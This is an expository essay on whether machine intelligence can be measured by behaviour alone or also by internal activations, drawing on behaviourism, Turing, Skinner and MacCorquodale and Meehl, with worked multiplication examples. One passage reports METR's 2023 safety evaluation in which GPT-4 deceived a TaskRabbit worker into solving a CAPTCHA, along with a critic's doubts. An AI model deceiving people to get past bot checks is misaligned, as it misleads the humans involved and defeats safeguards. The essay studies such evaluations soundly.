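# Behavioural evidence and theories of mechanism in measuring machine intelligence

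## Behaviour, internal states and what it means to measure them

Researchers measure machine intelligence to find out what an artificial intelligence (AI) system can do, and sometimes how it does it. Some of their evidence is behavioural, meaning the text, choices, tool calls and actions that a system produces in response to an input. Other evidence is internal, and comes from the computation between input and output. Some researchers hold that only behaviour can be measured reliably, because every interpretation of internal evidence depends on a contested theory of how minds or models work. Others reply that researchers cannot tell from behaviour alone whether a system is reasoning or repeating memorised answers, or whether its conduct is honest or staged for a test. Psychologists had the same dispute about people and rats in the early twentieth century, and much of the vocabulary comes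 from them.

### One answer, five records

A large language model is a neural network that has learned from a vast amount of text to predict what comes next. Suppose someone asks one for the product of 17 and 24, and it correctly answers 408. An experimenter with full access to the model could record five things about this event (the figures given for them are invented).

| Record | What it might contain | Kind of evidence |
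|---|---|---|
| Answer | "408" | Behaviour |
| Probabilities | 93% for "408", 4% for "418", the rest spread thinly | Behaviour |
| Response time | 0.8 seconds | Behaviour |
| Written reasoning | "17 × 20 = 340, 17 × 4 = 68, total 408" | Behaviour |
| Activations | Many thousands of numbers from the network's layers | Internal evidence |

At each step the network assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text, and the surrounding software picks one, often with some randomness, so the same question can yield 408 on one run and 418 on the next. It makes sense to count these probabilities as behaviour because they are the network's last output before the software picks, though not everyone uses the term this way. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's entry on model evaluation warns that reading a model's internal values and prompting it for an answer can lead to drastically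 different conclusions about what it can do.

Response time is a classic measure in psychology. Palminteri and Wu (2026), in *Beyond computational equivalence*, list it alongside movements, choices and verbal reports as something cognitive scientists can measure. Response time is a cruder measure for a language model, because it also depends on the hardware and how busy the servers are.

A model's written reasoning can seem to show its internal process, but it is output text and therefore behaviour, just as the answer is. A model that writes "17 × 20 = 340" when asked for 17 × 24 may or may not have reached 408 that way.

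Activations are the numbers that each layer of the network computes and passes to the next. The internal evidence consists of recordings of these activations and the results of changing them partway through the computation. Even with a complete recording, researchers still have to infer the mechanism, meaning the process inside the system that produces its behaviour.

From these records people draw conclusions of very different strength. The weakest is that the model gave this answer, and a transcript settles it.

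The claim that the model usually gets such problems right is bigger, and testing it requires many trials and a decision about which problems count. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes a similar case, in which a researcher tests whether a model can do mathematics by asking it 1,000 questions of the form "Calculate X * Y =", where X and Y are three-digit integers. The researcher then scores accuracy, the share of exact answers, and mean error, the average distance from the right answer. (For 17 × 24, accuracy treats 418 and 9 as equally wrong, and mean error does not.) There are 810,000 ordered pairs of three-digit numbers, so the test covers about 0.12% of them. Still, if the researcher draws the questions at random and the model gets 900 right, its success rate over all the pairs very probably lies within two percentage points of 90%.

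No such formula establishes that the model can multiply. That ability is a construct, a property that researchers infer from observations rather than observe directly. Cognitive scientists distinguish performance, what a system does on an occasion, from competence, what it is able to do under suitable conditions. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook by Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), gives the example of a child who fails a test of whether she understands other people's false beliefs because she did not understand the wording of the question. Similarly, a model that can multiply may fail a test because of the prompt's format. A model can also answer correctly without being able to multiply if "17 × 24 = 408" appeared in its training text.

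A system can also have an ability without using it on a given occasion. In the *Supplementary Discussion* to their paper, Palminteri and Wu (2026) distinguish whether a process is going on in an individual right now from whether a whole class of entities is capable of it. They are writing about consciousness, and they illustrate the first question with a friend who may be asleep on the couch and the second with the octopus. The same distinction applies to multiplication, since a model that can multiply may still have recalled 408 from memory this time.

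The strongest claim is that the model multiplies by a particular procedure. To find 17 × 24, it might add 17 × 20 to 17 × 4, subtract 17 from 17 × 25, or subtract the square of 3.5 from the square of 20.5. All of these give 408, so the answer alone can't show which procedure the model used. Van Duijn and colleagues describe two ways to look inside the model. An investigator can examine what information the activations encode, for instance whether they encode 68, the product of 17 and 4. The investigator can also intervene by changing the encoded 68 to 51 and checking whether the model now answers 391. If it does, the model was probably using the 68. If it doesn't, the 68 may have been present but unused.

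### Reliability and validity

Reliability is the degree to which repeating a measurement gives the same result. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what its users say it measures. A test can be reliable without having construct validity, though reliability is easily mistaken for evidence of it. In an invented example, two models each take a test four times, and its 100 multiplication problems have been on the web for years. Both models then take a test of 100 newly written problems of the same size, also four times.

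| | Published problems, correct out of 100 | New problems, correct out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 96, 95, 96, 97 | 31, 33, 30, 32 |
| Model B | 71, 72, 70, 71 | 70, 72, 71, 71 |

The scores in each set of four are within three points of each other, so both tests are highly reliable. Yet Model A comes out ahead on every run of the published test and far behind on every run of the new one. The obvious explanation is that Model A had met the published problems in training and stored many of the answers. For Model A, then, the published test largely measured memory. More runs would make its score more precise without correcting the wrong conclusion. If the software always picks the most probable continuation, a model will give practically the same answers on every run, so a test can be reliable whatever it measures.

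A test can also lack validity because it understates an ability. If the new test required answers in Roman numerals, Model B might drop to 12 out of 100 even though it could multiply as well as before. A test also cannot be valid without some reliability. If one unchanged model took a test four times and scored 20, 85, 40 and 66, the test would not be measuring any stable ability.

*On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* argues that a psychological test with reasonably good validity for humans can rest on assumptions that fail for AI systems. For example, a child who gets 17 × 24 right has almost certainly worked it out, because few people memorise thousands of products. We can't safely infer the same of a machine that can memorise an enormous amount.

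Researchers disagree about whether the remedy has to involve looking inside the model. Van Duijn and colleagues consider a claim about an ability best supported when the behaviour holds up as the tester varies the problems, the relevant quantities are present inside the model, and the model uses them. They reviewed the evidence on five capacities, from linguistic understanding to consciousness, and found that little research meets this standard and that behavioural evidence dominates for all five. This is partly because anyone can put questions to a model, while intervening on its activations requires access to its weights, the numbers fixed in training, which the owners of many leading models do not release.

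### Behaviourism and its three meanings

Experimental psychology began in the late nineteenth century as the study of conscious experience, with trained observers reporting their own sensations and thoughts. But laboratories could not reproduce each other's findings. In a notorious case cited in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Behaviorism*, they disagreed about whether thought without mental images exists. Watson's complaint was largely about reliability. In *Psychology as the Behaviorist Views it* (1913), he wrote that when a result failed to repeat, psychologists blamed the observer's poor training, whereas a physicist would have blamed the apparatus. He proposed dropping consciousness from psychology and making it a science of stimulus and response, whose goal was to predict and control behaviour. The school he founded dominated much of North American psychology between 1920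 and 1960, according to Green's (1997) introduction to the article.

In *Computing machinery and intelligence*, the mathematician Alan Turing (1950) made a comparable move for machines by replacing the question "Can machines think?" with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman and tries to work out which is which. A machine then takes the man's part, and the new question is whether the interrogator is wrong as often as before. Within a decade psychology was moving the other way. In 1959 the linguist Noam Chomsky reviewed *Verbal Behavior*, a book by the leading behaviourist B. F. Skinner, and argued that rewards and habits could not explain how small children come to produce and understand sentences they have never heard. Psychologists who were already frustrated by Skinner's restrictions began to explain behaviour by computations inside the head, an approach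 that drew heavily on Turing's own theory of computation. Unlike the private experiences that Watson had banned, the processes proposed by the new cognitive science were supposed to be as public and objective as any others in nature, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes.

People who call a view of AI "behaviourist" may mean any of three doctrines, and an argument against one often does not refute the others.

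Analytical behaviourism holds that being in a mental state is just having certain tendencies to behave. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Behaviorism* gives the example of believing that one has a dental appointment at two o'clock, which on this view is a family of tendencies that includes turning up at two. In the same way, "the model can multiply" would mean only that it tends to give correct products. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), a paper on assessing consciousness in AI, stresses that for views of this kind inner structure is no part of what a mental state is, so even a complete wiring diagram would make no difference to whether a system counts as having one.

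Analytic behaviourism faces serious objections. Braddon-Mitchell (1998), in *Behaviourism, analytic*, points out that people ordinarily take jealousy to cause jealous behaviour. If jealousy is only a tendency to behave that way, it cannot be the cause, since nothing causes itself. The definitions are also circular. Turning up at two shows a belief about the appointment only if the person wants to keep it, and wanting is another mental state. Rudolf Carnap and Carl Hempel, the philosophers who tried to make the translations exact, eventually gave up the project.

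Methodological behaviourism is the view that science should admit only observable behaviour as evidence about minds. It takes no position on what minds are. Watson's version also ruled out theorising about inner processes, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy includes that prohibition in its definition. A milder version allows such theories as long as the evidence for them is behavioural. Palminteri and Wu argue that modern cognitive science follows this milder version, despite claiming to have overthrown behaviourism, because it measures behaviour and proposes unobserved constructs such as memory, attention or consciousness to explain the measurements. They quote the consciousness theorist Bernard Baars, who wrote in 1986, "In this way, we are all behaviorists."

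Skinner rejected methodological behaviourism's division between public and private events. In the B. F. Skinner Foundation's *Cumulative Record. Chapter 28* (2023), he calls it "never good behaviorism", a position that was easy to defend but did not address private experience. Skinner's radical behaviourism treats thinking as something an organism does, so a science of behaviour has to cover it. The B. F. Skinner Foundation's *Contingencies of Reinforcement. Chapter 8* includes the line "The skin is not that important as a boundary". On this account, a person who multiplies 17 by 24 silently is behaving as much as one who does it aloud. Skinner objected to explaining the spoken part by the silent part, because both needed explaining. Applying this usage to language models would make an intermediate product that the network computes but never writes down count as behaviour, and there would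 be no point in asking whether behaviour is enough. The debate about AI therefore needs the narrower sense of the word, in which behaviour means only output.

### A strong thesis and a weak one

The view under debate descends from methodological behaviourism. Its strong form is that behaviour is the only reliable evidence of machine intelligence, and its weak form is that all other evidence must ultimately be checked against behaviour.

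"Reliable" in the strong form cannot have its technical meaning of repeatable, because activations are highly repeatable. The same network given the same input produces nearly identical activations each time, whereas a person's reaction times vary more. The doubt has to be about the step from the numbers to a conclusion such as "it is multiplying". That step may require a theoretical commitment, meaning that one has to accept a disputed account of how minds or models work before interpreting the evidence. According to the strong form, claims about internals always require such a commitment and claims about behaviour do not. The part about behaviour is open to question, since Model A's 96 out of 100 also needed interpreting.

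The weak form requires much less. An investigator can look for the number 68 in the activations and take the result seriously, provided that what they find eventually affects what the model does, as when replacing 68 with 51 changes the output from 408 to 391. This is close to what the philosopher Wilfrid Sellars regarded as behaviourism in a loose sense, the insistence on confirming psychological hypotheses by behavioural criteria. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this attitude as not truly exciting, because almost everyone who studies minds shares it.

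A single internal measurement would refute the strong form if it reliably exposed memorised answers that every available behavioural test had missed. The weak form would survive, because someone would have confirmed the measurement by watching the model fail on new problems. To refute the weak form, an internal finding would have to correctly contradict all of the system's behaviour, for instance by showing that a machine cannot multiply even though it gives the correct product for every pair of numbers anyone tries.

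## The argument that only behaviour can be measured reliably

Anyone who accepts the strong form of the thesis has to set aside a great deal of internal evidence that researchers can already collect. The case for doing so has four steps, though its defenders seldom give them all in one place:

1. A system's outputs are public, and anyone can check them by repeating the test.
2. Abilities and mechanisms do not show up in any record. Investigators infer them with the help of a theory about how minds or models work.
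3. For machines, no theory of this kind has enough support to rely on.
4. Evidence that depends on a poorly supported theory is unreliable.

It would follow that a machine's outputs are the only thing about its intelligence that anyone can measure reliably.

### Outputs are public and repeatable

Palminteri and Wu (2025), in *Beyond Computational Functionalism*, start from the idea that science studies public facts, which different people can check. In psychology these facts are behaviour, which psychologists explain using unobserved constructs. On this account, a scientist who says "I study consciousness" really means that she studies complex behaviour that justifies assuming consciousness exists.

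But a model's activations are also repeatable, and they are just as public as its outputs if anyone can download the model. The difficulty is in interpreting them. Palminteri and Wu partly concede that internal activity can be observed, since their list of observable phenomena ends with "perhaps also measurable neural data in a broader sense". Outputs can even be less repeatable than activations, because outsiders can't rerun last month's test on a chatbot if the company has since updated the model behind it. Outputs do have an advantage when a company keeps its weights private, but only because outsiders lack access, which the company could grant.

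Measuring outputs also depends on theory. *From Behaviorism to Neobehaviorism* (Suppes, 1975) looks back on the mathematical theories of learning that Suppes and others had built since the 1950s. Experimenters routinely estimated from their data how many stimuli a learner was responding to, without claiming to know which ones, even though people thought these theories dealt only with observable things. Even in the models that left stimuli out, the most important quantity was the probability of a response, which nobody can observe. If a person answers 408 on seven occasions out of ten, the underlying probability of that answer could plausibly be anywhere from about 35% to 93%, assuming it stayed the same throughout.

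A language model does not fully escape this problem, even though it computes a probability for every possible next piece of text. A correct answer may read "408", "four hundred and eight" or "The product is 408", and may follow any of countless different passages of written reasoning. Researchers have to decide which of these count as the same response, and then estimate their combined probability by sampling. They also differ on where behaviour begins. Some studies treat only the final output as the model's behaviour, as van Duijn and colleagues note, while others include the intermediate steps. The computer scientist and philosopher Rapaport (2026), in *Has AI Succeeded?*, prefers the word "output" because he finds "behavior" somewhat theory-laden.

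Still, scoring an answer takes very little theory. People who disagree about whether machines think can agree that "four hundred and eight" means 408, and anyone who dislikes the scoring rule can apply another one to the same transcripts. Suppes adds that he does not mean to challenge the distinction between theoretical and observational terms. Outputs are public and mostly repeatable, but activations are too, so if outputs deserve special trust, it must be for some other reason.

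### Inferring an ability takes a theory

People who test AI systems usually want to know more than how the system behaved during the test. *AI Safety Collides with the Overattribution Bias* (Rushing, 2024) describes safety evaluations as a behavioural method for finding latent abilities, such as deception or planning. In a well-known case from 2023, the testing organisation METR reported that OpenAI's GPT-4 had deceived a worker on the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit into solving a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to keep out bots. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell objected that testers had prompted the model heavily, and that it was unclear whether the model could form the beliefs that lying requires. Both sides could accept the transcript and still disagree about whether it showed autonomous deception.

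Palminteri and Wu describe the step from behaviour to a hidden property as an inference of the kind named after the eighteenth-century mathematician Thomas Bayes:

P(Z|X) ∝ P(X|Z) P(Z)

Here Z is the hidden property and X is the observed behaviour. P(Z), the prior, is how probable the property seemed before the test. P(X|Z) is the probability of the behaviour if the system has the property, and P(Z|X) is how probable the property should seem after the test. The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". They are writing about consciousness but intend the formula to cover any hidden property.

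Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 20% chance that a model can multiply, and the model then gets at least nine out of ten newly written problems right. A model that can multiply would score this well 80% of the time, say, and one that can't would do so 2% of the time. The researcher should now be about 91% confident that the model can multiply. Now suppose the problems had been on the web for years, so that a model that can't multiply would have a 60% chance of getting at least nine right from memory. The same score should then raise the researcher's confidence only to 25%.

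The two cases have the same prior and the same score, but different estimates of how a system *without* the ability would behave. The formula omits this estimate because it uses a proportionality sign, but the estimate is needed to calculate an actual probability. To make it, the researcher needs some idea of what models memorise and how they use it, which is a small theory of mechanism.

Inferring the mechanism itself from behaviour requires more theory. *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026), which compares the choices of language models with those of people, points out that different behaviour implies different mechanisms, but similar behaviour does not imply the same mechanism. Researchers can rely less on theory by claiming less. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) asks whether the beliefs that researchers elicit from a model predict its later behaviour, and leaves open whether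 a belief requires a particular kind of internal state. On this reading, "the model believes it" is mainly a tool for prediction, and researchers can check the predictions without examining the model's internals.

Inferring either abilities or mechanisms takes some theory, which creates a problem for the argument. If a poorly supported theory makes evidence unreliable, it does so whether the evidence is an activation or a correct answer. The argument would then leave us with reliable records of machines' outputs but no reliable evidence about their intelligence. To establish the strong thesis, its defenders have to explain why inferring ability from behaviour is more reliable than inferring it from activations.

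### Turing's answer to Jefferson

The best-known explanation is that we already take this step with other people. In a 1949 lecture, the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson said that no machine would equal a brain until it could write a sonnet "because of thoughts and emotions felt" and know that it had written it. He called a machine that merely signalled pleasure or grief "an easy contrivance".

Turing (1950) replied that, in its most extreme form, this view implies that the only way to be sure a machine thinks is to be the machine. By the same reasoning, the only way to know that another man thinks is to be that man. Turing allowed that this position, solipsism, might be the most logical one to hold, but he noted that people adopt "the polite convention that everyone thinks" instead of arguing endlessly about it. He expected most supporters of Jefferson's argument to give it up rather than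 become solipsists.

Turing also answered the worry about easy contrivances. Examiners already use a viva voce, an oral examination, to find out whether a student has understood something or "learnt it parrot fashion". Turing imagined one for a machine that had written a sonnet beginning "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day". The examiner asks whether "a spring day" would do as well, and the machine replies that it wouldn't scan. The examiner then suggests "a winter's day", which would scan, and the machine answers that nobody wants to be compared to one. When the examiner points out that Christmas is a winter's day, the machine says that the phrase means a typical winter's day rather than a special one. A recording of someone reading a sonnet could not answer such questions, so an examiner can expose this kind of mimicry without looking inside the machine.

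Konigsberg (2026), in *Beyond Behavior*, objects that the two cases are not alike. When a person tells us that they are in pain, we also know that they have a nervous system that processes injury, a body that can be hurt, and an evolutionary history in common with ours. We know too that they learned the word "pain" as a child by feeling it. Each of these facts independently supports what they tell us. A machine has none of this support, so its behaviour is the only evidence we can infer from.

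Palminteri and Wu can reply that their formula allows shared biology and development to count as part of the prior. People give a higher prior to creatures that resemble them, so the same behaviour convinces them sooner in a person than in a machine. But enough good evidence can overcome a low prior. Suppose an examiner thinks there is a 1% chance that a machine can understand poetry, and that a good viva is ten times as probable from a candidate that understands as from one that doesn't. One good viva should raise the examiner's confidence to about 9%, a second to 50% and a third to 91%.

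The reply is sound, but the factor of ten may be too high for a language model, which has learned from an enormous amount of literary criticism and might do well in the viva without understanding much. If a good performance is only twice as probable from a machine that understands as from one that doesn't, it takes seven good performances to raise the probability of understanding above 50%. Even seven may not be enough, since the same training could explain them all. Konigsberg's point therefore affects both the starting probability and the strength of the evidence, because each piece of behaviour is weaker evidence of understanding when the machine's training would lead it to talk like a person anyway.

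The prior for a person rests partly on facts about nerves and childhood, which are not behaviour in a test. According to Palminteri and Wu, priors change through the stream of behavioural evidence. But an examiner who learned that the machine had been trained on the test questions should become less confident at once, without seeing any further behaviour. If facts about a system's training can properly change the estimate, it is hard to see why facts about its activations can't.

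### Whether Turing was a behaviourist

Konigsberg reads Turing as having made behaviour sufficient evidence for intelligence, so that no further evidence is needed once a machine passes the imitation game. Many others have called the test behaviourist since the 1950s. The philosopher Diane Proudfoot (2020), in *Rethinking Turing's test and the philosophical implications*, gives three reasons to think they are wrong.

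Her first reason is that the game tests the interrogator. A machine does well if it fools the interrogator often enough, but this does not prove that it behaves like a human, since the interrogator may be gullible. Her second is that a behaviourist would just set the machine some tasks, and would have no use for the game's odd design, which involves deception and a human contestant. Her third comes from Turing's 1948 report, whose last section is headed "Intelligence as an emotional concept". In it he says that whether we regard something as intelligent depends as much on "our own state of mind and training" as on the thing itself.

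The same section of the report describes an early version of the game, limited to chess. A poor player faces either another poor player or a "paper machine", a person working through a program's rules with pencil and paper, and may find it hard to tell which. Turing had tried something like this himself. Proudfoot concludes that he thought of intelligence much as some philosophers think of colour. On this view, a computer is intelligent if it appears intelligent to an average interrogator in an unrestricted game, just as an object is red if it looks red to normal people in normal conditions. Her later *An Analysis of Turing's Criterion for 'Thinking'* (2022) stresses that this condition is sufficient but not necessary, because Turing accepted that an intelligent machine might fail.

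The first two reasons are weaker than the third. Nobody has a list of everything that makes a conversation human, so a behaviourist might sensibly use a human judge as a measuring instrument, with a human contestant for comparison. The 1948 passage is harder to explain away, although it concerns what we regard as intelligent, so one could read it as a remark about human psychology. We also risk reading too exact a doctrine into Turing. In an introduction to Turing's 1950 paper, Jack Copeland quotes Turing's friend Robin Gandy, who said that the paper was meant less as a penetrating contribution to philosophy than "as propaganda".

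Even on Proudfoot's reading, Turing kept the machinery out of the test. In the BBC radio discussion *Can Automatic Calculating Machines Be Said To Think?* (1952), the mathematician Max Newman said that, as he understood the test, nobody was allowed to "go behind the scenes" and criticise the machine's method. Turing agreed. His reason was that once people can see cause and effect at work in a brain, they stop regarding it as thinking and see "unimaginative donkey-work", not that evidence about the machinery is unreliable. If so, one observer could rightly call a machine intelligent while another, who had worked out its rules, rightly did not. That would be a strange basis for measurement, even if it may fairly describe how people use the word.

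Rapaport adopts much of this view and applies it to language models. A judge responds only to a system's output, so how the system passes does not affect the verdict. He compares the verdict to one in a television cooking contest, where a judge who hates blue cheese may mark down a dish that the other judges love. He also describes a conversation in which someone pretended to be Hamlet while talking to Eliza, a simple program from 1966 that imitated a psychotherapist. Near the end, Eliza happened to repeat an earlier remark at a point where it made the user see the play in a new way. The user was impressed, but that reaction was better evidence about the user than about Eliza.

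Rapaport's examples suggest that behavioural judgements are unreliable, since he expects an ordinary user and a sceptical expert to reach opposite verdicts on the same transcript. He also does not defend the strong thesis. "I'm a cognitive scientist, not a behaviorist", he writes, and he wants analyses of a model's statistical processing alongside psychological studies of its output. He claims only that people do, and perhaps must, judge a machine's intelligence by its output in their ordinary dealings with it.

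### How much support a theory needs

Nobody has a general theory of how language models work. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes the problem a system solves, the procedure it uses and the physical process that carries out the procedure. Researchers tend to think they know the problem, since they choose the training objective, but methods for explaining the procedure and the physical process are still far from accounting for all of a model's behaviours and capabilities. Van Duijn and colleagues observe that an engineer who knew everything about a model's architecture and training data still might not be able to predict its responses. Theories borrowed from the study of human minds are no more reliable. Palminteri and Wu criticise researchers who decide whether a machine is conscious by checking it for the computations that some theory of human consciousness requires,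 because this method assumes that the theory is correct.

All this counts strongly against sweeping claims. But the claim that a model used the number 68 as a step towards 408 does not require a theory of everything the model does. If the claim is true, changing the 68 should change the answer to match, and researchers can test whether it does. They can misinterpret such experiments, but a local claim about a mechanism can still have good support without a complete theory.

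Evidence also isn't worthless just because it depends on a doubtful theory. Suppose a researcher thinks a model is equally likely to have worked out its answer or recalled it from memory, and then finds a certain pattern in the activations. According to one theory, the pattern appears 90% of the time when a model works out an answer and 5% of the time when it recalls one. If the theory is wrong, the pattern would appear half the time in either case. The researcher's confidence that the model worked out the answer should then depend on how much they trust the theory.

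| Probability that the theory is right | Confidence after seeing the pattern |
|---|---|
| 100% | 95% |
| 50% | 72% |
| 10% | 54% |

Evidence that depends on a theory weakens gradually as the theory becomes more doubtful. If the theory has an even chance of being right, the evidence still raises the researcher's confidence from 50% to 72%, but if the theory has only one chance in ten, the evidence is nearly useless.

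A defender of the argument could reasonably answer that nobody knows the probability that such a theory is right, so the figures in the table are guesses. That is a good reason not to base a serious decision on one reading of a model's activations. But the probability that a model without the ability would pass a behavioural test is often a guess too. The argument treats a matter of degree as all or nothing, and some critics of behavioural testing make the same mistake in the other direction. Rushing describes, and rejects, a rule that a passed test counts for nothing unless there is a theoretical reason to think the system could have the ability.

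### Who holds the strong thesis

Palminteri and Wu do not fully accept this argument, though they write that behaviour "and nothing else!" is what needs explaining. They also say that observations have no value without theories to explain and predict them. They depart from the argument most clearly when they discuss the Super-Super-Spartans, whom the philosopher Hilary Putnam invented in the 1960s. These people feel pain as we do but have trained themselves never to show it. A visiting scientist from Athens sees no sign of pain and concludes that they feel none. Palminteri and Wu think she is right to conclude this from the evidence she has, but they add that she would change her mind if she came back with neural recording devices and found the markers of pain.

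Internal evidence would then have outweighed all of the Spartans' behaviour. This is still compatible with the weak form of the thesis, because the scientist could only have learned to recognise the neural markers of pain from people who show pain in their behaviour.

Suppes comes much closer to the strong thesis, though he is writing about people and animals. He holds that mental events in others "can be known only from behavioristic evidence", but he allows psychologists to assume as much unobserved inner structure as they need to explain that evidence. He reasons that nobody can tell from a computer's hardware which programs people will write for it, and he thinks brains are much the same. He says that no dissection of the left hemisphere will show whether the person spoke English or Russian.

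This argument does not apply to neural networks, even if it holds for brains. In a neural network, the hardware is the chip, and studying the chip would reveal little about the model running on it. But the weights and activations are part of the software, so a researcher who records them is watching the program run, which Suppes thought was impossible for someone studying the brain.

Some present-day followers of Skinner describe neural networks in his terms. The final output is overt behaviour, the activity of the earlier layers is covert behaviour, and the prompt is the stimulus that sets the occasion for a response. Training corresponds to the law of effect, which Skinner formalised as operant conditioning: actions with good consequences become more frequent. These followers see little point in tracing how a network computes an answer, since many different inner structures could have produced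 the same behaviour under the same training. They explain the behaviour by the training, together with the network's capacity and initial design.

This position is bolder than methodological behaviourism, but it does not support the strong thesis either. That thesis depends on a contrast between behaviour and inner activity, which disappears if inner activity counts as behaviour. The objection to internal evidence here is that it explains little, not that it is unreliable.

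Suppes's own mathematics bears on that complaint. He distinguishes telling a child who gets 7 + 5 wrong that the answer is 12 from telling the child only that the answer was wrong. In his theory, a learner who is always given the correct response eventually comes to share the structure of the simple machine it is learning to imitate. A learner told only "right" or "wrong" is guaranteed to match the machine's answers, but may not share its structure. Language models get both kinds of feedback, the first when they learn to predict text and the second when developers reward them for correct solutions. So a behaviourist can agree with the critics that good answers don't show which mechanism produced them, but disagree about whether the mechanism matters once the answers are right.

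## What theories of inner processes cost and what they earn

A behaviourist can accept that a mechanism exists and still doubt that it matters once the answers are right. Skinner thought that a theory about what happens between a stimulus and a response could hold back the study of behaviour even if it was true. His opponents replied that such theories let psychologists predict and explain things they would otherwise have missed. They were arguing about pigeons, rats and people, but the same drawbacks and benefits arise when someone explains a language model's answers by its reasoning or understanding.

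### Skinner's case against theories

In *Are Theories of Learning Necessary?*, Skinner (1950) used "theory" to mean an explanation of an observed fact by events "at some other level of observation", which scientists describe in different terms and measure, if at all, in different units. His definition excluded guesses about how an experiment will turn out and the assumption that nature is orderly.

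Psychologists had three kinds of theory. Some appealed to the nervous system, for instance to new connections between nerve cells. Others appealed to mental events, such as a rat's expectation of food. The rest appealed to processes that nobody claimed to observe. A statement about nerve cells becomes a theory when a psychologist uses it to explain why a dog salivates at a bell, though it is not a theory for a neurophysiologist, who studies nerve cells directly. By the same reasoning, a statement about a network's activations becomes a theory when someone uses it to explain the network's answers, even if the activations were recorded accurately.

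Skinner's main objection was that theories draw attention away from the variables that control behaviour. If we say that a rat runs down a path because it expects food, we have to explain the expectation, which is at least as hard as explaining the running. People tend to forget this and feel that they have their answer. Suppose a language model gets 90% of three-digit multiplications right but only 20% of six-digit ones. A tester might say that it doesn't really understand multiplication and stop there, without finding out whether the failures depend on the number of digits, the number of carries, or whether the model may write out its working. The tester can change all of these, and users could use the results to decide when to trust the model.

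He also thought that theories waste effort, because most are eventually discarded, along with most of the research done to test them. And he accused psychologists of using theories to avoid dealing with untidy data. When an animal escaped from a puzzle box faster and faster, they called this mere performance and said that the learning was happening somewhere else, perhaps in the strength of a bond. This let them suppose that the learning was smooth even though the escape times were erratic. Anyone who separates competence from performance runs the same risk, since a tester who attributes every failure to performance can defend a claim about competence indefinitely.

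Skinner instead counted how often an animal responded and studied what changed the rate. Much of his paper is about extinction, the decline in responding after rewards stop. According to one theory, responding builds up an inhibition, and difficult responses build up more of it than easy ones. Skinner described an experiment in which a pigeon hung in a jacket that left only its head and neck free, and the experimenter made a key easier or harder to peck by changing how far the bird had to reach. The bird pecked more slowly when it had to reach further, but its rate changed as soon as the distance did. If the hard pecks had built up inhibition, the bird would have stayed slow for a while after returning to an easy position.

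Skinner suggested instead that responding declines partly because a session without food is unfamiliar. To make it more familiar, he trained pigeons with food that came at irregular intervals, the longest more than 21 minutes. One of these birds later pecked more than 6,000 times without food, and its rate changed little. Skinner did not count his suggestion as a theory, because it did not refer to a process at another level.

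These results show that research can be productive without theories of inner processes. They give weaker support to the claim that such theories get in the way. The jacket experiment is informative largely because a theory had predicted a different result, and Skinner called difficulty "especially relevant" because other researchers had used it to test that theory. An experimenter could try endless variables, and a theory helps the experimenter choose which to try first. Skinner preferred to choose them by common sense, which is a poorer guide to language models than to animals because people have so little experience with these models.

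### Summaries and claims that something exists

Skinner did allow one kind of theory, a compact formal summary of the data. MacCorquodale and Meehl (1948), in *On a Distinction Between Hypothetical Constructs and Intervening Variables*, had already distinguished this kind from the kind he opposed. An intervening variable only summarises observations, whereas a hypothetical construct is an unobserved thing or process that is claimed to exist.

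MacCorquodale and Meehl illustrated the difference with electrical resistance and the electron. To say that a wire has a resistance of 2 ohms is to say that 6 volts will drive 3 amperes through it, 12 volts will drive 6 amperes, and so on. Anyone who accepts all these results has accepted the resistance. But a person could accept every reading ever taken and still not believe in electrons, because a statement about electrons goes beyond the readings that support it. They called this extra content "surplus meaning", a phrase they took from the philosopher Hans Reichenbach.

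Their main example from psychology was "habit strength", which the learning theorist Clark Hull calculated from four things an experimenter can measure. One part of his formula depends only on N, the number of rewards the animal has received:

1 − e^(−iN)

Here e is about 2.718 and i is a constant that Hull fitted to the data. If i is 0.1, this quantity is 0.63 after 10 rewards and 0.86 after 20. MacCorquodale and Meehl named it "cumulative reinforcement" and argued that a critic who doubted its existence could only be doubting that responses depend on the number of rewards in this way. They calculated that one could regroup the terms of Hull's formula into 15 equivalent sets of intervening variables, and convenience would be the only reason to choose one set over another. But if Hull adds that habit strength is a state of the nervous system, that claim could be false even if his formula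 fits perfectly.

An AI system's ability score is an intervening variable as long as it only summarises results. A world model is a hypothetical construct, an internal representation of some part of the world that the system keeps up to date and uses to choose its outputs. Suppose a language model reads the moves of many unfinished chess games and suggests a legal next move in 98% of them.

| | Legal-move score | World model of the chessboard |
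|---|---|---|
| Claim | The model suggested a legal move in 98% of the games | Something inside the model represents where the pieces are, and the model uses it |
| How it could be wrong | Someone made a mistake in the scoring | The model has no such representation, even if all its moves are legal |
| Reason to accept it | It is a convenient summary | It is probably true, given the moves and what else is known about such networks |

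The model might lack a world model and still score 98% if it had learned which moves usually follow which.

A summary that covers several measurements can also be a substantial claim. Physicists can measure an electric current by how much silver it deposits, how far it deflects a needle or how much hydrogen it releases from water. Nobody could have known from definitions alone that these methods would agree. Similarly, a single multiplication score that covers typed answers, multiple-choice questions and word problems suggests that models good at one are good at the others. If they aren't, the score is misleading, and a tester can discover this without looking inside any model.

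MacCorquodale and Meehl worried mainly that theorists shift from one kind of concept to the other without noticing. Psychoanalysts might introduce "libido" as a name for a person's sexual needs, then later say that it flows, gets dammed up and turns into anxiety. MacCorquodale and Meehl objected that these causal properties had been added without acknowledgement, and that physiology made them hard to believe, since the nervous system has no pipes for libido to flow through. They did not object to libido being unobservable.

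The meaning of "reasoning ability" can change in the same way. At first it is a model's average score on a set of reasoning problems. Then someone says that the model solved a new problem *because* it has a high reasoning ability. This explains the success only if the ability is something more than the average score, which is a claim about what happens inside the model and needs evidence.

MacCorquodale and Meehl's remedy was to require that a hypothetical construct fit what is known at the next level down, which for psychology is physiology. Skinner had avoided the risk of being proved wrong about inner events by making no claims about them. For a neural network, the next level down is the weights and activations. A researcher who says that a network has a world model therefore takes a bigger risk than one who reports a score, but the claim is much easier to check than a claim about libido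 was in 1948.

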